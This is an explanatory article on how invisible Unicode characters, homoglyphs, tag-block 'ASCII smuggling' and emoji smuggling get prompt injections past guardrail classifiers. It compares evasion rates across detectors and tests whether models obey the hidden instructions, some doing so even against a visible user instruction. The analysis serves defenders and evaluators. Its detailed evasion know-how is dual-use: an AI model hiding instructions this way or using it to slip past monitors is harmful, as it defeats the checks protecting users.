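# How invisible and obfuscated characters get past prompt-injection classifiers

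## What does a prompt-injection classifier do, and which characters can mislead it?

A prompt-injection classifier is a program that inspects text on its way to a large language model and estimates whether the text contains an attack. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants, receive the developer's instructions, the user's request, and any documents the application has fetched as one stream. Nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from material to work on. Prompt injection exploits this with text that gets the model to follow instructions its developer or user did not intend.

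NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes direct prompt injection as an attack by the person using the system, who types instructions meant to override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a web page, file or email that the model later processes, and the user is often the victim. One of NIST's examples is an email containing instructions for a mail program's assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model ignore its safety training, for instance to answer a request it would normally refuse. The categories overlap in practice because injected text can contain a jailbreak.

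The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first among risks to language-model applications for the third year running, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (August 2026). The ranking reflects expert judgement. Prompt injection would have missed the top ten on recorded incidents alone, and OWASP attributes the low number of incidents to the effort security teams already put into stopping it.

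### One email on its way to the model

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's email. One message, from a lender offering business funding, includes an instruction near the bottom for any AI assistant to recommend this lender above all others.

As a precaution, an application can run that message through a guardrail before sending it to the language model. A guardrail is a system around a language model that inspects inputs or outputs and can block them. It contains the detector, a classifier that labels text as malicious or benign. The language model that the detector protects is called the target model.

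The detector's software cuts the email into tokens, the units (whole words, fragments of words, single characters) that a model processes, and the detector computes one raw number for each label. A standard formula called softmax turns the raw numbers into probabilities. With two labels, the score for "malicious" is

$$s = \frac{e^{z_m}}{e^{z_m} + e^{z_b}}$$

where $z_m$ and $z_b$ are the raw numbers for "malicious" and "benign". The score always lies between 0 and 1. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, the documentation of a freely available detector, gives two sample values: 0.001 for "Hello, world!" and 1.000 for a text that opens by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions.

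The application then compares the score $s$ with a threshold $t$. If $s$ reaches $t$, the guardrail blocks the email. Otherwise, the application pastes the email into the target model's input next to the user's request. The target model splits the email's characters into tokens with its own tokenizer, so it may interpret the email differently than the classifier did.

Prompt Guard handles at most 512 tokens at a time, so Meta recommends splitting longer text into segments and scanning each one. Meta's *Prompt-Guard-86M* documents the first version, which labelled text as "benign", "injection" or "jailbreak". A request to recommend one product over all others counts as "injection", which is harmless when a user types it but suspicious when it appears in a web page the user wanted to search. Meta therefore advised developers to screen third-party text for both kinds of attack and the user's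 own messages for jailbreaks only. Version 2 dropped the distinction and outputs only "benign" or "malicious".

### Setting the threshold

A low threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless mail. This second effect is usually measured by the false positive rate, the share of benign texts that a detector labels malicious. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of how detectors perform on unfamiliar attacks, runs each detector on a collection of benign texts and sets the threshold $t$ at the score below which 99% of them fall. This aims for a false positive rate of 1%.

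Many developers presumably skip this step and leave the threshold at 0.5, which *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a test suite for detectors, treats as the default for a practitioner who does no adaptation. That value is arbitrary, because the same score can mean very different things from two detectors. When *PIDS-Bench* searched for better thresholds, it arrived at 0.002 for a detector from the security company ProtectAI and 0.986 for another called DeBERTa-PI.

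A classifier's false positive rate also varies with the kind of text. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that the second version of ProtectAI's classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of the benign tool outputs in AgentDojo, a test environment for AI agents (systems in which a language model calls software tools step by step). Because an agent may read several tool outputs during one task, these false alarms would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks.

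Detectors also miss attacks that nobody has altered. *From Detection to Decision* (2026) ran two Prompt Guard models at their default thresholds, and both missed more than 90% of the attacks. The benchmark was a deliberately constructed mixture, so the figure is not an estimate of the miss rate in an ordinary inbox. Every experiment on altered characters needs a baseline miss rate, the share of malicious samples that the detector labels benign before anyone alters them. If a detector already misses nine in ten unaltered attacks, altering the characters can cause few additional misses.

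### What kinds of program do this work

Most openly available detectors are small encoder models. An encoder converts a whole text into numbers that describe it and doesn't generate text. Developers fine-tune a general-purpose encoder by training it further on examples of attacks and harmless text. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) tested six detectors, four of which were fine-tuned encoders: two from ProtectAI with 184 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), Meta's Prompt Guard, and one from Vijil. A fifth, Nvidia's NeMo Guard Jailbreak Detect, applies a simpler statistical classifier to numerical summaries of the text.

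Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions named 86M and 22M, but *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) counts 278.8 million parameters in the 86M version, including those for a vocabulary of about 251,000 tokens. The name evidently leaves out most of the vocabulary table. By either count, the detector is far smaller than the models it protects, because it has to check every incoming text quickly and with little compute.

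Other detectors are closed commercial services, such as Azure Prompt Shield, the sixth system that Hackett and colleagues tested. It runs on Microsoft's servers and returns a label without a score, so outsiders cannot see how close a text came to the classification threshold. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which proposes a faster filter, puts the network delay of commercial moderation services at 100 to 300 milliseconds and argues that real-time applications need an answer in under 100 milliseconds.

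Developers can also use a language model as the judge. They can ask a general model whether a text is an attack, or use a model fine-tuned to write out a verdict; *Opir* (2026) lists Llama Guard, ShieldGemma and several others of this kind. These models are larger than the encoders. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) compared fifteen guard models of between 0.5 and 15 billion parameters, and typical response times ran from about 20 milliseconds for a one-billion-parameter Llama Guard to 243 milliseconds for an eight-billion-parameter Nvidia model. *Opir* attributes the slowness to the way these models produce their verdict, one token after another.

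When an LLM judge answers in words without giving a score, the wording of its prompt, rather than a threshold, determines how readily it flags a text. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested the same Llama model with four differently worded prompts on about 10,000 texts. The results ranged from catching 11% of indirect injections and falsely flagging 1.4% of benign texts to catching 93% and falsely flagging 18.9%. A detection rate reported for an LLM judge is therefore close to meaningless without the prompt.

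### From code points to tokens

Computers store text as numbers. Unicode, the standard that nearly all modern software uses, assigns every character a number called a code point, conventionally written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits. Capital A, for example, is U+0041. The font and the program that displays the text determine how each code point looks on the screen, and they draw nothing for some code points.

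For *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025), researchers displayed each of the 235 code points in Unicode's "Control" and "Format" categories in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. They found that 130 left no visible trace. They caution that a character invisible in one program may appear as a box or a gap in another.

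A language model's tokenizer processes the code points stored in a text, including any that are invisible on screen, unless an earlier step has removed them. Attackers can exploit this difference between what the model receives and what a person sees by altering the code points of an instruction that stays visible or by hiding an instruction completely.

### Character perturbations

A character perturbation changes the characters of an instruction but leaves it recognisable. For example, someone could write "funding" with a digit as "fund1ng", with accents as "fündïng", or in the full-width letters of East Asian typesetting as "ｆｕｎｄｉｎｇ". They could also reverse it to "gnidnuf", which a person can still work out. Other changes leave the word looking normal. Someone could replace the Latin "i" with a homoglyph, a character that looks the same but has a different code point, such as the Cyrillic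 "і". They could also insert an invisible character between two letters, the best-known being the zero-width space (U+200B).

*ResumeShield* (2026), a defence for software that screens job applications, gives a fair idea of what defenders look for. Its detector reports zero-width spaces and joiners, soft hyphens (which mark where a word may break across lines) and the control characters that switch text between left-to-right and right-to-left. It also reports any word that mixes Latin letters with those of another alphabet, the usual sign of a homoglyph.

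The example that will recur in what follows comes from phishing emails that Microsoft (2026) analysed. The senders had put one invisible character into the middle of the word "funding":

fun⟨U+E0020⟩ding

The angle brackets stand for a code point that most programs do not draw. It belongs to a Unicode block called Tags, whose 128 code points run from U+E0000 to U+E007F. What arrives depends on the recipient:

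| Recipient | What it receives |
|---|---|
| A person looking at the screen | funding |
| A keyword filter that searches for "funding" | "fun", an unknown character, "ding": no match |
| A model whose software keeps the character | Perhaps "fun", one or more rare tokens, "ding" |
| A model whose software removes the character first | funding |

The last row depends on normalization, which rewrites text into a standard form, for example by mapping variant characters to ordinary ones or removing invisible ones. The third row is vaguer because tokenizers differ. Microsoft points out that a filter may represent the clean word as one familiar token or a familiar sequence of tokens, and that the inserted character can break the word into pieces the filter has rarely processed. The detector and the target model can be in different rows. For example, the detector may get fragments while the target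 model still recovers the word, which is what the attacker needs.

### Hidden encodings

A hidden encoding is an instruction rewritten entirely in invisible characters. An attacker can write one using Unicode's Tags block, which contains invisible copies of the ordinary keyboard characters. For example, U+E0041 corresponds to "A" and U+E0061 to "a". Security researchers call this technique ASCII smuggling, after the older character set that the block copies. Unicode's designers meant the block for marking the language of a text, but it is now rarely used that way. Its main legitimate use today is in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, whose encodings include a short run of tag characters.

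"Emoji smuggling" similarly hides text in variation selectors, invisible code points that normally determine which version of the preceding character a program draws. An attacker encodes the text as a string of these selectors and attaches it to an emoji, so the reader sees only the emoji. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026), an evaluation of how models respond to invisible instructions, also covers messages written in binary code, with zero-width characters standing for the zeros and ones. Such hidden instructions still count as prompt injection under OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, which states that an injection need not be visible or readable to people as long as the model parses it.

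The altered "funding" is a character perturbation, even though its one invisible character comes from the Tags block. That character doesn't spell out any text and only splits a word that remains visible. An example's category depends on whether its invisible characters encode the message or only interrupt it.

The target model has to recognise damaged words when an attack uses a perturbation, whereas a hidden encoding requires it to decode an entire sentence from characters that rarely occur in ordinary text and then treat the result as an instruction.

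### The two conditions for a successful attack

The lender's email succeeds only if the detector misses the planted sentence and the target model acts on it. The evasion rate measures the first condition, as the share of malicious samples that a detector labels benign after alteration. The compliance rate measures the second, as the share of cases in which the target model follows the altered or hidden instruction. Many papers call the evasion rate "attack success rate", which can be confusing. Hackett and colleagues count an attack as successful when the detector labels the altered text benign. They checked for themselves whether the altered prompts still functioned, but they acknowledge that the effect of the changes on the target model needs more rigorous measurement.

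The chance that an attack succeeds is a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{missed}) \times P(\text{complied with} \mid \text{missed})$$

If a detector misses 90 of 100 altered emails and the target model obeys 18 of those 90, the evasion rate is 90% and the attack succeeds 18% of the time. That success rate is the evasion rate multiplied by the model's compliance rate, which has to be measured on the emails that got through (here 20%). A compliance rate measured on all 100 emails will probably overstate the danger if the ones that evade the detector are the most garbled. It can also understate the danger if the emails that get through are disproportionately the ones the target model will obey. This would happen if the detector's failures correlate with those of the model it monitors, which NIST warns may be the case.

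## How far do detection rates fall when the characters are changed?

Phishers changed characters to get past filters before researchers measured how well the trick works. *Fall of Giants* (2021), a study of commercial text-analysis services, describes a phishing method that the security team Avanan discovered in late 2018. Phishers got emails past Microsoft's Office 365 filters by putting zero-width characters in the middle of malicious web addresses. *Fall of Giants* says it is the first known study of how these characters affect machine-learning models, and it identifies 24 that an attacker could use.

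### Four kinds of invisible change

Two months later, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, widened the question to any change that leaves the text looking the same on screen. They tested four kinds: invisible characters, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions. A reordering stores the letters in a scrambled order and adds control characters that make the screen show them in the right order. A deletion adds an extra letter followed by a backspace character, so the stored text contains "funxding" while the screen shows "funding".

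Deletions are the hardest of the four to use in practice, because most systems drop the deleted text when somebody copies and pastes it. Invisible characters and homoglyphs are more likely to survive. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026), a study of text-message spam filters, sent both over SMS and its successor RCS, and they arrived intact and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

Boucher and colleagues allowed zero to five changes per sentence and used a search program to choose them. For each sentence, the program tried different changes in different positions, measured how the model's output shifted, and kept the versions that disrupted it most. It needed no access to the model's internals. The search took 18 seconds on average for a toxic comment and 432 seconds for a sentence to be translated.

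Boucher and colleagues ran the search on eight models, five open and three commercial, covering five tasks. Recognising toxic comments is the task most like prompt-injection detection, since in both cases a classifier has to pick out texts that somebody wants to get past it. On 250 toxic sentences, homoglyphs, reorderings and deletions degraded the performance of IBM's Toxic Content Classifier by up to 75%. Invisible characters had no effect on that classifier, on a model that finds names in text, or on one that labels emotions. Boucher and colleagues think that these models had either been trained on text containing the characters or, more likely, used tokenizers that discard them, in which case the classifier received the original sentence.

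The other classifiers did no better against the changes that reached them. A single change markedly lowered the accuracy of one model, which decides whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. With five changes, the search program could make the model give an answer chosen in advance in up to 80.0% of attempts, compared with about 33% by chance. That maximum was 79.6% when the program received only the model's final label, without probabilities. A service that returns only a label, as Azure Prompt Shield does, therefore probably gains little protection from withholding its scores.

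Sentences that the search altered to confuse Google Translate also degraded the output of Microsoft's translation service, and vice versa, although the test used only 20 sentences per service.

### Twelve alterations and six detectors

Hackett and colleagues tested guardrails for language models. They altered 476 prompt injections and 78 jailbreaks with twelve character techniques and ran them through the six detectors introduced above. Their set of techniques is broader than the one in *Bad Characters* and much more visible. Besides zero-width characters and homoglyphs, it includes accents on letters, digits in place of letters, extra spaces and upside-down text, all of which a reader would notice. Two of the twelve, emoji smuggling and Unicode tags, are hidden encodings. The technique called "deletion" leaves letters out and doesn't involve backspace characters.

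The techniques are also fixed. Each one treats every text by the same rule, and nobody searched for the placement that would hurt a particular detector most. The results therefore show what an attacker achieves with almost no effort, and a patient attacker might do better with the same characters. (Hackett and colleagues also tested attacks that substitute whole words, and these evaded detectors too.)

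Five of the detectors have results for prompt injections. The sixth, from Nvidia, is a jailbreak detector. Averaged over the five, the techniques differ enormously:

| Alteration | Average share of prompt injections missed |
|---|---|
| Emoji smuggling | 100% |
| Unicode tags | 90.15% |
| The nine other techniques, taken together | about 63% |
| Deletion of letters | 26.82% |
| None | about 24% |

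The figures for the nine other techniques and for unaltered text follow by arithmetic from the published averages. Deleting letters had almost no effect. Its evasion rate was 27%, but the same detectors missed about 24% of the injections when they were unaltered.

The 100% figure for emoji smuggling needs a different correction. Mindgard's *Outsmarting AI Guardrails with Invisible Characters and Adversarial Prompts*, a summary of the results by the company where several of the researchers work, explains that the detectors' tokenizers strip out the text hidden in the emoji before classification. The classifier therefore received only an emoji, for which "benign" is the correct label, and a more accurate classifier given the same input would have done no better. Evading the detector also doesn't mean that the attack succeeds. *Reverse CAPTCHA* found that models almost never obeyed invisible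 instructions when they had neither tools nor hints for decoding them.

### Subtracting the attacks that detectors already missed

Vijil's detector missed the most altered injections, at 87.95%. ProtectAI's first version missed 77.32%, Azure Prompt Shield 71.98%, Meta's Prompt Guard 70.44%, and ProtectAI's second version only 20.26%. This ranking partly reflects how poorly some detectors caught injections even before the characters were changed. Azure detected only 58.92% of unaltered injections, and ProtectAI's first version only 38.31%.

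If $M$ is the baseline miss rate and $E$ the evasion rate, the rise $E - M$ is the part that the altered characters can account for. Dividing by the share that the detector originally caught gives the fraction of its detections that it lost:

$$L = \frac{E - M}{1 - M}$$

Azure, for example, detected about 59 of every 100 unaltered injections and 28 of every 100 altered ones, a relative drop of 52%.

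| Detector | Missed before ($M$) | Missed after ($E$) | Rise in points | Detections lost ($L$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vijil | about 1% | 87.95% | 87 | 88% |
| Meta Prompt Guard | under 1% | 70.44% | 70 | 70% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 41.08% | 71.98% | 31 | 52% |
| ProtectAI, version 1 | 61.69% | 77.32% | 16 | 41% |
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 15.85% | 20.26% | 4 | 5% |

Prompt Guard and ProtectAI's first version now rank in the opposite order. Prompt Guard had the lower evasion rate, but nearly all of its misses appeared only after the characters were changed, whereas ProtectAI's first version already missed most injections before the change. $E$ still matters when deciding whether to install a detector, since a missed attack does the same damage whatever caused the miss. But $E$ alone is a misleading measure of the effect of altered characters, and for ProtectAI's first version it overstates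 that effect about fivefold.

The subtraction is approximate because the two columns don't seem to be based on the same texts. The evasion tests used 476 injections, but Azure's baseline detection rate of 58.92% is 383 out of 650, and no whole number out of 476 gives that percentage. The other baselines also fit 650. If the 476 were selected from the 650, the 174 texts left out could include anywhere from none to all of the texts that Azure missed, up to 174 of its 267 misses. Its baseline miss rate on the remaining 476 could therefore be between 20% and 56%, and the rise in that rate between 16 and 52 points.

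Only a very unusual selection would produce those extremes, but they show how much each result could depend on the selection. Vijil and Prompt Guard missed so few of the 650 that no selection could change their figures by more than a point or two. For ProtectAI's first version, the true change could be anything from a 30-point rise to a 7-point fall.

The small rise of 4 points for ProtectAI's second version averages two opposite effects. Emoji smuggling and Unicode tags got more injections past the detector, while the other ten techniques, on average, got fewer past it. The detector's evasion rates for the twelve techniques add up to about 243 percentage points. Emoji smuggling accounts for 100 of them. Unicode tags account for at least 51, because the average for tags over the five detectors is 90.15% and the other four can contribute no more than 100 each. This leaves between 43 and 92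 points for the remaining ten techniques, an average of roughly 4% to 9% each, compared with the 15.85% of injections that the detector missed before anyone altered them.

This detector missed the hidden encodings, but on average it caught more attacks altered with homoglyphs, accents, zero-width characters and the remaining techniques than attacks in plain text. It missed under a tenth of the visibly or invisibly perturbed injections, while Prompt Guard, by the same calculation, missed about two thirds. That gap is hard to reconcile with Mindgard's conclusion from the study that there is no best guardrail because none consistently outperformed the others.

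### What the test leaves out

A detector can get better at catching altered attacks simply by treating unusual characters as a sign of malice. ProtectAI's second version may do this, in which case it might also flag a harmless email full of accented names or emoji. Hackett and colleagues report no false positive rates, so their experiment can't show whether it does. Prompt Guard's near-perfect result on unaltered injections is hard to interpret for the same reason, since a program that labelled every text malicious would catch 100% of them.

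In *GATE AI*, a benchmark report from a company with its own detector, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) complain that published evaluations often use a threshold tuned separately for each dataset or don't disclose the threshold. Two detection rates are hardly comparable without their false positive rates.

The choice of attacks matters as well. Prompt Guard missed under 1% of the unaltered injections here, yet two Prompt Guard models missed more than 90% in the benchmark *From Detection to Decision*. A gap this large reflects differences between the two collections of text more than the quality of the detectors. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) merged twenty public datasets into 444,498 distinct attack instructions for their survey, *SoK*, and found that common benchmarks do not cover the full range of possible attacks. They also found that only about 2% of the distinct submissions from two public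 hacking competitions had achieved their goal, so a text that a dataset labels as an attack may never have worked on any model, even before anyone changed its characters.

The results are also limited because the six detectors date from 2023 to early 2025 and include only one closed commercial service, Azure Prompt Shield. The researchers began notifying the vendors in February 2024 and finished in April 2025. According to Mindgard, which sells security testing for AI applications and so has an interest in the subject, all the vendors agreed to publication, and Microsoft and Nvidia acknowledged the problems. By the time Hackett and colleagues presented the work at a workshop in Vienna in August 2025, Meta had replaced its detector with Prompt Guard 2, and a hosted service such as Azure's could already have changed since the tests. Mindgard has published the original and altered texts and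 the experiment outputs, so others can rerun the comparison on newer systems.

### Tests that count false alarms

*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* tests fifteen guard models on a related task, detecting harmful requests in general, using a Russian test set. Each harmful request is paired with a benign one on a related subject, such as pharmacology for drugs. The developers altered both requests in eight ways, including spelling Russian words in Latin letters, typing on the wrong keyboard layout, replacing characters and inserting symbols. All of these changes are visible, so the results don't apply to zero-width characters or hidden encodings.

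Twelve of the fifteen models missed more harmful requests after the alterations, with rises of between 6 and 19 percentage points. The three Llama Guard models missed fewer. A selection shows the pattern:

| Guard model | Harmful requests missed: clean, altered | Benign requests flagged: clean, altered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 8%, 15% | 3%, 5% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-0.6B | 12%, 31% | 3%, 5% |
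| PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol | 22%, 41% | 4%, 8% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 43%, 38% | 2%, 8% |
| Llama-Guard-4-12B | 38%, 16% | 7%, 24% |

Llama Guard 4 had fewer misses when requests were misspelt, but it also flagged more than three times as many benign ones (last column). It had apparently become more likely to flag any request. The same change may explain the surprisingly good results of ProtectAI's second version, so it is worth checking how often that model flags misspelt benign requests.

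The increases for the other models are far smaller than the 70 and 87 points for Prompt Guard and Vijil. The difference can't safely be credited to better detectors, because the language, the task and the alterations all changed at once. Judging by the sizes of the sets, thousands of the clean requests also have no altered version. The company behind HiveTraceGuard-Pro built the test and used it while developing that model. HiveTraceGuard-Pro had one of the lowest miss rates on altered requests, at 13%, but it also flagged 13% of the altered benign ones. On benign text typed with the wrong keyboard layout, an occasional mistake for people who switch between Russian and English keyboards, its false positive rate was 26.2%, up from 1.6% on clean text.

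In Chinese, attackers can also disguise a character by splitting it into its component parts or swapping it for a similar shape from another script. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) measured how well language models moderate such text. When both the key words and their surroundings contained split characters, models of the Intern family scored 67.0 out of 100 for conditional accuracy. Telling the models in the prompt that the text might be obfuscated raised the score to 78.0. For characters swapped across scripts, the same hint raised it from 54.8 to 63.0. A language model acting as a judge evidently doesn't always look for disguised characters unless prompted to, and prompting only partly solves the problem.

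By contrast, Mashaido and Das (2026), in *On the Geometric Limits of Transformer Defenses against Obfuscation Attacks*, report near-perfect classification by several small encoders of the BERT family on prompts that combined homoglyphs, zero-width characters and noise from punctuation or emoji. Small size alone therefore does not make a detector fail. But the encoders represent each prompt as a point in a high-dimensional space, and some altered prompts lay very close to clean ones, with a smallest distance of 1.02. Mashaido and Das take this as evidence of a fragility that the scores don't show. The evidence is suggestive, but the smallest distance depends on a single pair of prompts, and 1.02 is only meaningful when compared with the usual distance between prompts.

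### How many letters an attacker has to change

Boucher and colleagues needed one to five well-placed changes to disrupt a classifier. Hackett and colleagues applied their techniques throughout the text, for instance by putting zero-width characters or spaces between the letters. The difference matters to a defender because a text with three foreign characters is harder to detect by simple counting than one with three hundred.

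*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured this ground for a detector of AI-written text, again a neighbouring task. The detector is a fine-tuned RoBERTa model, an encoder of the same general type as many prompt-injection detectors. It caught every sample before alteration, so there is no baseline miss rate to subtract. The researchers then replaced a growing share of the letters with homoglyphs:

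| Letters replaced | Average number per text | Texts missed | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0.981 |
| 5% | 14.6 | 13% | 0.868 |
| 10% | 29.7 | 32% | 0.682 |
| 15% | 45.1 | 40% | 0.600 |
| 20% | 60.2 | 41% | 0.590 |
| 30% | 89.3 | 41% | 0.584 |

Most of the drop in detection occurs between replacement rates of 5% and 15%, and adding more homoglyphs after that has almost no effect. About six in ten texts were still detected with almost ninety foreign letters in them. Fifteen replacements produced an evasion rate of only 13%, a weak result compared with what *Bad Characters* reports for a handful of changes. The tasks differ, but placement probably explains much of the gap, since Boucher and colleagues searched for each sentence's most vulnerable positions.

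At every level of replacement, the average score almost equals the share of texts that the detector still caught: 0.868 when it caught 87%, 0.682 when it caught 68%, and 0.590 when it caught 59%. Most texts probably kept a score near 1 while the rest dropped to nearly 0, since the averages would not track the detection rate so closely if every score had fallen a little. If so, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to, say, 0.3 would recover very few of the lost detections.

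## Does the target model still follow the altered instruction?

An email that gets past the detector harms the user only if the target model follows the planted instruction. Hackett and colleagues placed their detectors in front of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, but they don't report how often it complied, and they acknowledge this limitation. *PIDS-Bench* deliberately excludes the target model so that misses and false alarms reflect only the filter's performance. Damianakis and Psounis count an attack as successful only if the model's response achieves the attacker's goal.

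Studies that check the model's response can still count failed attacks as successes. In *Experimental Evaluation of Non-Natural Language Prompt Injection Attacks on LLMs*, Nguyen, Kumar and colleagues sent 14 models harmful requests in disguised forms, including Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. Several small open models couldn't decode the Base64 and gave unrelated replies. The study counts unrelated and unclear replies as successful attacks, so its average success rate of 46% for Base64 includes replies from models that didn't understand the request.

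### A quiz with hidden answers

In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, the independent researcher Marcus Graves tested models with 30 trivia questions. Invisible text in the same message as each question tells the model to reply with a word other than the correct answer, such as VIOLET, so the reply shows which instruction the model followed. Graves wrote the invisible text either in Unicode tags or in binary code made of zero-width characters. "Reply VIOLET" takes 12 invisible characters in tags and 96 in binary.

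The models got varying amounts of help. In the hardest condition, nothing indicated that the message contained hidden text. In another, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) named the code points and stated that they encoded an instruction. A full hint also explained how to decode them. The last condition kept the full hint but changed the hidden text to an order to ignore all previous instructions. Every model took the quiz with and without a tool for running Python code. Including control questions with no hidden text, the five models produced 8,308 outputs. Graves counted an output as compliant only if it gave the hidden answer and left out the visible one.

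Without hints or tools, no model complied more than 1.1% of the time. With tools but no hints, compliance ranged from 0 to 11%. With both, it reached 98 to 100% for the most susceptible pairs of model and encoding. The averages over all hint levels conceal this jump:

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Zero-width binary | Unicode tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 22.5% |
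| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% | 18.2% | 43.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% | 20.6% | 0.1% |

(The last two columns combine the runs with and without tools.)

These averages overstate the danger from an ordinary email because three of the four conditions included a hint, and someone who only sends an email cannot add one to the developer's system prompt. An attacker who also controls the description of a tool the model uses, for example, might plant a hint there. Graves therefore treats the hinted results as a measure of what models can decode, and the unhinted results as a measure of how readily they obey hidden text on their own.

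The two providers' models differ in which encoding they follow more often. With tools and hints, GPT-5.2 obeyed about 70% of the instructions written in zero-width characters and almost none of those in tag characters. Claude Opus 4 obeyed every instruction in tag characters and 48 to 68% of the zero-width ones. Graves suggests that each provider's tokenizer preserves one kind of character better than the other, but did not inspect the tokenizers.

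The order to ignore previous instructions seemed to lower Opus 4's compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% and raise Sonnet 4's from 43.7% to 59.6%. The comparison is unfair because every such order came with the full hint, while the published averages are consistent only if the harmless-sounding group includes cases with a partial hint or none. Sonnet's rise may just reflect the better hints, and the true drop for Opus is probably larger than 8 points.

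### Hidden instructions in homework

Newer models have replaced most of those in the quiz, and some of the newer ones follow instructions in tags without any help. The most recent measurements come from *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless, 2026), which describes a tool for teachers that hides an instruction in tags inside a homework assignment. If a student pastes the assignment into a chatbot and the chatbot follows the instruction, its reply ends with a telltale code.

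In tests on 5 August 2026, Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash included the code in all 18 replies, six from each model. GPT-5.6 Sol never produced it. Claude Opus 5 read the hidden instruction and told the user what it was, but did not follow it.

An earlier round tested older models, with twelve trials each. Claude models up to version 4, the GPT-4 family, Gemini, Grok 4 Fast and the large Qwen3 model received the top rating, for obeying every time. DeepSeek V3 obeyed in a minority of trials, and Llama 3 and 4 never did. These ratings also draw on vendors' statements and other people's tests, so they are weaker evidence than the August figures.

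The top rating for Claude 4 seems to conflict with the quiz, in which Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 almost never followed instructions encoded in tags without hints and tools. A difference in what the tests required may partly explain this. In the quiz, a model could comply only by giving the user a wrong answer, and a reply with both answers did not count. The homework test let the model complete the assignment and add a line at the end. The lender's planted sentence is closer to the homework test, since an assistant can summarise the morning's email accurately and still recommend the lender.

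A model may still follow the altered instruction when it conflicts with the user's wishes. When Aiersilan and colleagues added a visible instruction to leave out any reminders, closing lines or codes, Grok 4.5 still produced the code in five of six trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in all six. Only the smaller Gemini 3.6 Flash followed the visible instruction every time.

Telling the model that the pasted text was data, not instructions, worked much better, and the code appeared in only one of 16 valid trials across the three models. An application can take a similar approach to indirect prompt injection by labelling an email as third-party material. The homework arrived in the user's own message, which models normally treat as a source of instructions, so the 18 out of 18 result probably overstates how often the same models would obey a labelled email.

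The results for OpenAI's models may have a simpler explanation than the one Graves proposes. Aiersilan and colleagues infer that ChatGPT removes tags before the model receives them. If the OpenAI API that Graves used also removed them, that would explain why GPT-5.2 failed on tags but decoded zero-width characters. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that the API does so, and GPT-4o-mini's near-zero results on both encodings may just mean that it is bad at decoding.

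Reports about Claude also disagree. According to Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini*, the security company FireTail found in September 2025 that Claude appeared to remove tags, but Aiersilan and colleagues list them as reaching the model. A vendor can filter its chat product but not its API, or change either one without notice, so a compliance rate applies only to the product tested and the time of the test.

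Tags may be easier for models to read than most other hidden encodings. *Sneaky Bits*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, reports that many models interpret them directly as instructions. Text hidden in an emoji seems harder to read. In FireTail's *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs*, Gemini detected unusual characters in an emoji that concealed the word "hello" but couldn't decode them. It followed hidden instructions once the visible part of the prompt explained the encoding. Grok did so on a second attempt, but ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Meta's assistant did not. FireTail sells monitoring for such attacks and doesn't say how many trials it ran.

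### Reading words full of invisible characters

With a character perturbation, the model has to recognise damaged words rather than decode a code. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues tested how much damage models tolerate in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025). They wanted to discourage cheating in online exams, so they inserted one, two or three invisible variation selectors after every visible character of a problem. The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, and from Luogu, a Chinese programming contest site.

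The share of GSM8K problems that models solved depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Unaltered | One per character | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

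"Thinking" means that the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Results on the programming problems were similar. With three insertions per character, DeepSeek-Reasoner's score fell from 60.8 to 40.8 out of 100, and Qwen3-30B's fell from 53.2 to 0.8.

An attacker can make the altered text far easier for the target model to read than this. The phishers who altered "funding" inserted one character into the word, not one after every letter. Repeating the same character also helps. In one comparison, Qwen3-30B solved 2.2% of the problems when the inserted characters were drawn at random from a set of 256, but 67.1% when the character was always the same. The zero-width technique that Hackett and colleagues used repeats a single character. Longer altered text is harder for the model to read, though. Putting a long irrelevant introduction before each problem, with one insertion per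 character throughout, cut the same model's accuracy from 57.5% to 22.3%.

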